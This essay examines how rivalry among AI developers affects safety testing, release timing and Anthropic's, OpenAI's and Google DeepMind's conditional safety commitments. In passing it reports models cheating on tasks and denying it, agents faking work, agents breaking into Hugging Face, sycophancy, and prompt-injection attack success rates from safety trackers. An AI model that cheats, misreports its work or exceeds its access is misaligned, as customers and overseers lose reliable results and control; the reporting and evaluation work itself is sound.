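Better tests can make a race to the bottom in this sense possible, because they can make waiting worthwhile. If testing reveals very little, two companies acting together may prefer to release and learn from the result, so no such race can occur. When the loss from an unsafe release equals what a safe one earns in a period, the main distortion is early release at risks a little above 50 percent, then excessive waiting as the risk grows. Above about 73 percent, neither company releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

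Legal liability could correct part of the problem. Choi and colleagues recommend setting it at D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to customers from a safe system, relative to the company's own gain. If customers gain as much as the company does, the company should pay for half of the harm. Two companies acting together would then choose the release timing that is best for society, but two rivals might still race for market share, so the economists see a case for direct rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

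The model fixes the number of companies at two, unlike the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so it cannot show whether a third would shorten testing further. A third company might increase the reward for releasing early, but it would also give the others another release to learn from. The results depend on other assumptions too. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), which also studies competing firms with a first-mover advantage, concludes that they release earlier than would be best for society.

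The model's most important restriction when applied to real launches is that it covers only systems expected to lose money in the first period. A company that expects to profit immediately releases at once, with or without a rival. The model also includes only two options, releasing now or testing for a whole period, whereas most of the disputes inside OpenAI have been about days or weeks.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

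OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could talk and interpret images, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry through a new procedure for checking catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and the testers fit their evaluations into one week. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, put the time at nine days and reported that staff worked more than 20 hours a day.

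Sources said OpenAI chose the launch date mainly because of Google. They said OpenAI knew roughly what Google was about to announce and wanted to take attention away from it. Safety teams asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

A representative of OpenAI's testing team confirmed much of this to the Post. He acknowledged the timing had been "squeezed" but considered the week sufficient. The team had rehearsed beforehand, and in April he and company leaders had agreed that if it found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more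 time for testing in future.

The compressed schedule is well established because someone responsible for the tests admitted it. The evidence about Google is good but weaker. It comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the launch, and OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The coincidence of dates supports the sources' account, although a company can time an announcement to annoy a competitor without reducing its tests. This date left little time for testing because the final model was ready so late.

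It is harder to tell whether the rush led OpenAI to release a dangerous model. According to one of the sources, OpenAI had not completed or verified all the tests by launch day, and a researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's limit for persuasion, the model's ability to change people's minds. A "high" rating would have barred the release under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI rated persuasion "borderline medium" in the system card, its published safety report on the model, and blamed the later, higher scores on a flaw in the method. If the researcher was right, longer testing might have stopped the launch.

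Many OpenAI employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. It looks like a product that a monopolist in the two-company model would also have released without waiting a whole period. Rivalry seems to have affected how many days of testing came before the launch, a real effect but a smaller one than the model describes. GPT-4o's excessive flattery of users became a public controversy only about a year after the launch, whereas the model assumes that a release quickly settles all questions about safety.

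Kahn and colleagues described similar disputes over o1, a model trained to reason through problems, which OpenAI released in September 2024. One source said that Altman pushed to release it almost immediately after training, while many teams thought it was not ready. Staff were still refining its behavior after the launch, a step that OpenAI normally finished beforehand. OpenAI reportedly wanted to show investors during a funding round that it was ahead of its competitors. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that the release had demonstrated rigorous testing. In this case, competition affected the release date through OpenAI's need to impress investors, rather than through a particular launch by another company.

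### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to a summary by Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. The newspaper cited eight people, whom JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes as staff and outside testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester told the Financial Times that companies should be growing more cautious as models improved.

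The complaints also concerned which models OpenAI tested. Testers can give a model extra training on specialized data, for example in biology, to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that the company tested "checkpoints", versions from before the end of development, and then released a different version. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient.

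Automation could save a lot of time on tests with fixed questions and answers. It helps less when an expert has to explore what a new model can do, so it would at best partly address the concerns of testers who said they needed more time.

Eight people with direct experience are good evidence that testing time fell, but weaker evidence of why. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a report on the newspaper's findings, mentions OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge as background, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals it was trying to stay ahead of. Neither describes a decision to end a particular test early because of a rival's plans, as the GPT-4o sources did. Rivalry is still a plausible cause, especially because it gives companies a reason to release more often. A developer that releases a new model every month or two cannot study each one for six months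 first, though it may need less time for a small update than for a new generation.

All of these reports concern OpenAI, so they provide no basis for estimating how much the industry as a whole has reduced its testing, and unsourced percentages should carry no weight. OpenAI may also look worse than its competitors only because more of its employees have spoken to reporters. There are signs of pressure at Anthropic too. Choi and colleagues quote the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left the company in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". The quoted passage does not mention a shortened test or a particular release.

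By the summer of 2026, the independent testing organization METR had better access to an OpenAI model than the testers of 2025 had described. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning, though good access does not guarantee enough time for testing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

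### The code red of December 2025

OpenAI changed its plans in response to Google's Gemini 3. In a "code red" memo on 1 December 2025, Sam Altman asked staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days later.

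The timing suggests a rushed reply to Google, and some reporting supports this. An article from The Verge, reposted by TechYes, said before the launch that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 up from later in December to the 9th because of competition. It also cautioned that OpenAI's dates often change, sometimes because of technical problems or a lack of server capacity. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a delay so that they could improve the model.

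OpenAI's executives disagreed, telling reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, said that the code red had helped but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". The company had worked on the model for many months, and selected business customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean the model existed before the memo.

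Both accounts can be true, since a company can spend months on a model and still bring its launch forward by a week or two. A company can also launch early without cutting safety tests, and none of these reports says that OpenAI cut them for GPT-5.2. The employees who wanted more time may have wanted it to improve the model's quality. Simo said the model had improved on almost every measure of safety and that OpenAI released models only after following its safety procedures.

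The memo's best documented effect was on how OpenAI used its staff and computing power. Its effect on safety is ambiguous, because the projects it delayed included autonomous agents, which can cause kinds of harm that a chatbot cannot. Pressure from Google may therefore have slowed one of OpenAI's riskier products while speeding up a more familiar one.

### Models that developers held back

Rivalry does not always decide the release date. In 2026 OpenAI withheld a strong model, designed to work alone for long periods, while other developers were close behind. The model had taken unwanted actions that existing tests had not anticipated. OpenAI developed new tests from these failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The company's unreleased systems were clearly capable by this time, since about two months earlier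 it had announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for this restraint, since customers do not want an agent that ignores their instructions. Its decision to limit access to a cybersecurity model is a stronger counterexample, because such a model mainly endangers people who are not OpenAI's customers. PYMNTS reported the decision as Anthropic took first place in the rankings. A company that limits access can still compete, because it can sell to selected customers and announce its achievement.

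Anthropic acted at an earlier stage in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model even though its closest rivals were only a few points behind. These decisions all came from leading companies. Developers trying to catch up may find restraint harder, since they have fewer customers to keep and more to gain from being noticed.

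## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

The developers that held models back in 2026 did so by choice, and could reverse that choice if a rival gained ground. A promise made in advance should be harder to reverse, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made safety promises that depend on what other developers do. Some of these conditional commitments require a company to be more careful if its rivals are careful too, while others let it relax its precautions if a rival is careless.

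### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI published a charter on how it would pursue AGI. It feared that late-stage development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

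In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a promise to join the winner reduces enmity, because a team that expects to do so loses less by coming second.

The weakness is that the charter lets only OpenAI decide whether a rival has the right values, takes enough care and is close enough to success. Anthropic is a plausible candidate in December 2026, given its focus on safety and its narrow lead in capability. But the two companies still compete for the same customers, and OpenAI would give up a great deal of revenue by concluding that Anthropic qualifies.

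### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy set out numbered AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce the next level's safeguards. The company called these rules "if-then commitments", and they depended on the abilities of its own models, not on what rivals did.

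Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improve faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The policy had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later broadened it. Williams and Freund compared the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

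The first exception required an impending disaster, but the second required only a competitor with similar technology and weaker safeguards, which is common in a close race. From then on, Anthropic's promise to pause depended on its rivals' behavior.

Few people noticed the exception because it was in a footnote. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily think Anthropic had committed to pause even if its rivals did not, and said Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

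### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had worked in some respects, such as pushing the company to build filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biology and chemistry. But the company had also found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.

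Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described a level of security that would stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and had concluded that this level was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by this stage, but the US government had turned its attention to economic growth and competitiveness.

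The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it moved protection against theft by states to the recommendations. Williams and Freund explain that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals had none. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do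 so or if it has a clear lead.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged on its policy page that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. The timing fits Anthropic's complaint that the thresholds were hard to apply, but it also fits the suspicion that a company will relax a rule just before it becomes burdensome.

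In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Special rules apply to arguments about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already create. If Anthropic thinks the industry's AI poses a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

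### The three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three scenarios in which the company's obligations depend on competitors. The policy took effect on 8 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it was apparently still current in mid-November, when the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August.

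| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until and unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
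| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have developed a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable frontier models, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
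| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the main risks significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, without necessarily delaying anything |

"Highly capable" refers to the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely.

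Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Suppose that Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards are both about to build highly capable models. Neither of the first two scenarios applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic would still have to carry out its own safety plans and publish its reports. It also says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix, and since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks best, though this does not commit it to doing so.

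Both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty about them has the same effect as a careless rival. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often know too little to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

Zinner reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind or when they will arrive, so it is unclear whether the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model in the appendix's sense.

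Public evidence does not show that Anthropic has a significant lead, since OpenAI's best released model is close behind. There is also no strong public evidence that every close competitor has contained catastrophic risk, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The appendix therefore probably does not require Anthropic to delay, unless the company knows something that outsiders do not.

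### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind adjust to rivals

OpenAI tests models for severe risks under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

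This clause sets a higher bar for relaxing safeguards than Anthropic's 2024 exception did. OpenAI's strict safeguards stay in place while it is uncertain about a rival, whereas Anthropic's present policy imposes no duty to delay when Anthropic is uncertain. But the requirement to have stronger safeguards than the other developer depends on how strong that developer's are. If a rival has almost none, OpenAI can meet the requirement with very little, and the only other limit is its own judgement about overall risk.

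Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer uses them, and it recommended these safeguards to the whole industry. It added that its own use of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The clause sets no specific trigger and does not require Google to confirm anything about a rival first, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google has kept its commitment.

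### Whether a lone pause would help

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has expressed similar concerns, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Whether they are right depends partly on how the risks of different developers combine. Suppose that three developers each run an independent 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 percent. If one developer stops and the others carry on unchanged, it falls to 19 percent. The pause would increase the overall risk only if it raised the risk from each of the other two above about 14.6 percent. This could happen if the developer that stopped had been supplying the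 others with safety methods or restraining them by example. But under Polborn's assumption of a single hidden threshold, the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone. A more careful developer then removes no risk by stopping, so even a small loss of influence would make the pause harmful.

Anthropic's argument also relies on its belief that it is more responsible than the companies that would overtake it. Any developer can believe this about itself. If the three leading companies all believe it, each thinks that continuing serves the public, so all of them continue.

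Anthropic's recent behavior shows that the argument does not rule out shorter delays. At the end of November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A leading company can evidently wait for weeks without a promise from its rivals. This is weak evidence about whether one could pause for a year, which is closer to what the old policy might have required.

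### What an unreliable promise is worth

Critics of the rewrite object that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. A commitment that a company can drop under competitive pressure gives little assurance, because competition is the main reason to expect the company to cut corners. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026) that Anthropic can change the document at any time, so readers should treat it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), he credited the company with admitting the change in advance, but wrote that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them made future trust harder, including between AI companies.

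A conditional commitment, in which a developer offers to be careful if its rivals are careful, depends on those rivals believing the offer. Anthropic has withdrawn one promise, so it has to work harder to make the next one believable.

Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first, then became more positive. They consider three options Anthropic had when it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. It could have paused and, by its own reasoning, fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and replace it with other measures. They prefer the last, because an honest account of what a company will do is better than a commitment it will not follow. The old rule had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold,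 since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

They argue that something valuable was still lost, because a pause by a leading developer might have moved governments to act. The warning would have been believable because the developer was giving something up to make it. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while carrying on will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own frameworks without copying its Risk Reports. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending or staffing for its safety goals.

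Williams and Freund add that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Future of Life Institute founder Max Tegmark goes further in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, blaming the companies for the race because they did not try to turn their voluntary commitments into law while they had the chance.

It is hard to say how much assurance the rewrite removed, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. If they were right, the public lost less protection than it seemed to, but it had also been relying on a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

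### Three developers, three promises

Three developers could each sincerely promise to be careful as long as both of the others are. They would all keep their promises if all three were careful, but also if all three were careless, because then none would have two careful rivals. The promises alone do not determine which of these happens.

Now suppose that A decides to be careful whatever the others do. B still waits for C, and C for B, so both can remain careless without breaking their promises. A's decision would oblige them to be careful only if they had set a weaker condition, such as at least one rival being careful. Anthropic's second scenario uses the stricter condition, since it requires strong evidence about *all* competitors with highly capable models. Each new company that reaches that level can therefore prevent the condition from being met.

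Such promises are even more fragile when developers cannot reliably verify what their rivals are doing. Suppose all three developers are careful, but each has only an 80 percent chance of confirming this about any one rival, independently of the other checks. Each developer has to check two others, so there are six checks, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If one fails, a developer that needs proof stops being careful, and the others follow once they notice. The chance that every check succeeds is 64 percent with two developers and about 1 percent with five, which have to make 20 checks.

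A different default would help. Suppose developers stay careful until they find evidence of carelessness, as under OpenAI's clause, and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Three careful developers would then stay careful about 74 percent of the time. But a developer could secretly cut corners and benefit from the others' restraint until they noticed.

An outside inspector would help too. If one trusted organization checked each of the three developers once, with the same 80 percent chance of confirming that the developer was careful, and gave everyone the results, only three checks would have to succeed, and the chance of that is 51 percent. For five developers it would be 33 percent, compared with 1 percent without the inspector.

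None of this would keep companies cooperating on safety if each preferred to be careless while the others were careful. In Choi and colleagues' model, companies have that preference when the reward for releasing first is large enough.

### Evidence about rivals

Companies are reluctant to release the evidence that conditional promises require. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including scores for unreleased models, so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

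Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but if every developer withholds such information, none will have good evidence about the others.

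Even people with access to a company's data can be unsure whether its models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the automated research threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it. If people who have seen the data are this unsure, a competitor that has not seen it will struggle to find the "clear evidence" that Anthropic's first scenario requires.

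METR's work shows that an outsider can publish a judgement about a developer without revealing the confidential information behind it. Rivals could rely on such judgements if they trusted the evaluator. But METR measured how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and a rival deciding whether to stay careful would also need to know how good Anthropic's safeguards were.

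## When competition makes AI safer

AI developers can push one another to be safer without any agreement between them. If careful work brings one developer more customers or better staff, its rivals have a selfish reason to copy it. The result is a race to the top, in which developers raise their precautions to match or exceed a rival's. Customers may drive this race by paying for reliable, obedient systems, and researchers may drive it by choosing employers partly on safety. One company's practice can also become the standard that the public and governments expect of the others. A monopolist would face little of this pressure because its customers and staff would have no competitor to switch to.

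### Rivalry as a push toward alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure on companies to release models quickly has improved alignment, meaning how well a system does what its developers and users intend. A company in a hurry needs tools that find a model's faults fast. Many people worry, however, that haste leads companies to skimp on testing.

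Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds realistic conversations with the model being tested and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior. A second model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave the company its first alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning a number engineers can try to improve with each version. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while capabilities rose, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress.

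He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies mostly discover what is safe through trial and error. If so, more developers could help, because they would try different methods and could learn from each other's results.

The trend Rinehart describes is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that competition was the cause. Alignment methods might have improved just as fast with only two companies. Rinehart also calls xAI "a different story altogether", though it competes in the same market. A score that engineers work to improve can also become a worse measure of what they care about. In July 2026, three months after his essay, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.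 Rinehart warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. Wildavsky's method also works only when people can survive mistakes and learn from them.

### What customers pay for

Customers have good reason to care about some kinds of misbehavior. Researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety noticed that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A customer who needed a real rendering would have wasted money. The more work people give agents, the more they lose from faults like this.

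Buyers can now compare models on such behavior. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the 17 tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

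Even the lowest of these rates is worrying. Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent with an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each of 100 tasks would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

The results count against a simple race to the bottom. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the top of the capability rankings and cheats least, so a company can compete without accepting a dishonest agent. OpenAI and Anthropic models take the first seven places. Anthropic owes much of its growth to programming agents, whose customers suffer directly from faked work, so the customer argument predicts its good results. But both companies can afford extensive alignment research, which would produce the same pattern.

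We can learn little from the spread about how the number of developers affects safety, because all 20 models come from the same crowded market and nobody can test the models that a less crowded one would have produced. The spread also shows that rivalry does not guarantee good behavior, since xAI faces the same competitors as OpenAI. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6, so much of the variation must come from how a company builds each model.

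Buyers also have to decide which test to trust. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on Gray Swan's prompt injection test. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3 percent of cases against Argon and 2.5 percent against Carbon, compared with 94.3 percent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

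CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's cheating test, ranked models differently from Gray Swan. IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, cheating 11 percent of the time, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent, with Gemini at 75 percent and Grok at 78 percent. Although OpenAI holds the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking, any OpenAI model in the CheatBench comparison must have cheated at least 39 percent of the time. The two organizations set different tasks and may have tested different model versions, but both ranked Grok at or near the bottom.

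Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another comparison, also meant to help buyers choose, of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes his company's tracker will start a "race to the top". Both comparisons appeared in early December, so it is too early to know whether buyers or developers will respond.

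### ChatGPT users and the Pentagon deal

There is better evidence that users respond to how a company behaves in public. On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US Defense Department use its models in classified systems. Anthropic had refused similar terms because it did not want its models used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On Saturday, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295 percent higher than on Friday, according to Singh (2026), in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*. The typical daily change over the previous month had been 9 percent.

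ChatGPT downloads fell 13 percent that Saturday, after rising 14 percent on Friday. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, when they passed ChatGPT's daily total in the United States for the first time. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI was working with the department to clarify that nobody could use its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services under the revised terms.

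A competitor made this protest much easier, because people could leave ChatGPT without giving up chatbots. OpenAI responded within days. But the deal was probably not the only cause. The News' *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’* reports that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT had begun in early February, partly over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The analytics firm Similarweb cautioned that other factors may have contributed to Claude's rise, according to Qazinform's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal*. The percentages also don't measure how many people left. Even if uninstalls quadrupled, they may still be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and the figures cover only a few days.

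The protest concerned a contract reported in the news, but users could not see how the armed forces were using the models they already had. People who moved to Claude for ethical reasons could hardly have taken that use into account. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

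### What buyers cannot see

Users notice wrong answers, and a business may notice that an agent has faked its work, but neither can easily tell how well a developer protects its models from theft. A hostile state that stole a frontier model could remove the safeguards and use the model against people who were never the developer's customers.

Security at the leading companies is weak by this standard. Assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was well below what they would need against a capable state such as China. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security could not stop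 the most sophisticated state hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

A developer has a private reason to protect its models, since a thief could also hand them to a competitor, but evidently that has not been enough. Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development. Customers would notice the slowdown but not the added security.

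A small chance of catastrophe is even harder to observe. Suppose one developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more careful rival's have a 1 in 10,000 chance. After ten years there is a 99 percent chance that the riskier developer has caused no catastrophe, so its record would probably look as clean as its rival's. Even a customer who knew the difference would gain little by switching, because a global catastrophe would hurt the careful developer's customers too.

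### Where researchers choose to work

Researchers applying to an AI developer can learn more about its testing and security than customers can, because they can ask researchers who work there and know something about both. A company that loses good candidates over safety may therefore improve practices that would never affect its sales.

Amodei tries to use this deliberately. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, quotes him saying in a 2024 talk that after about five such explanations, the rival "gets really sick of it" and ends up with a team doing the same work.

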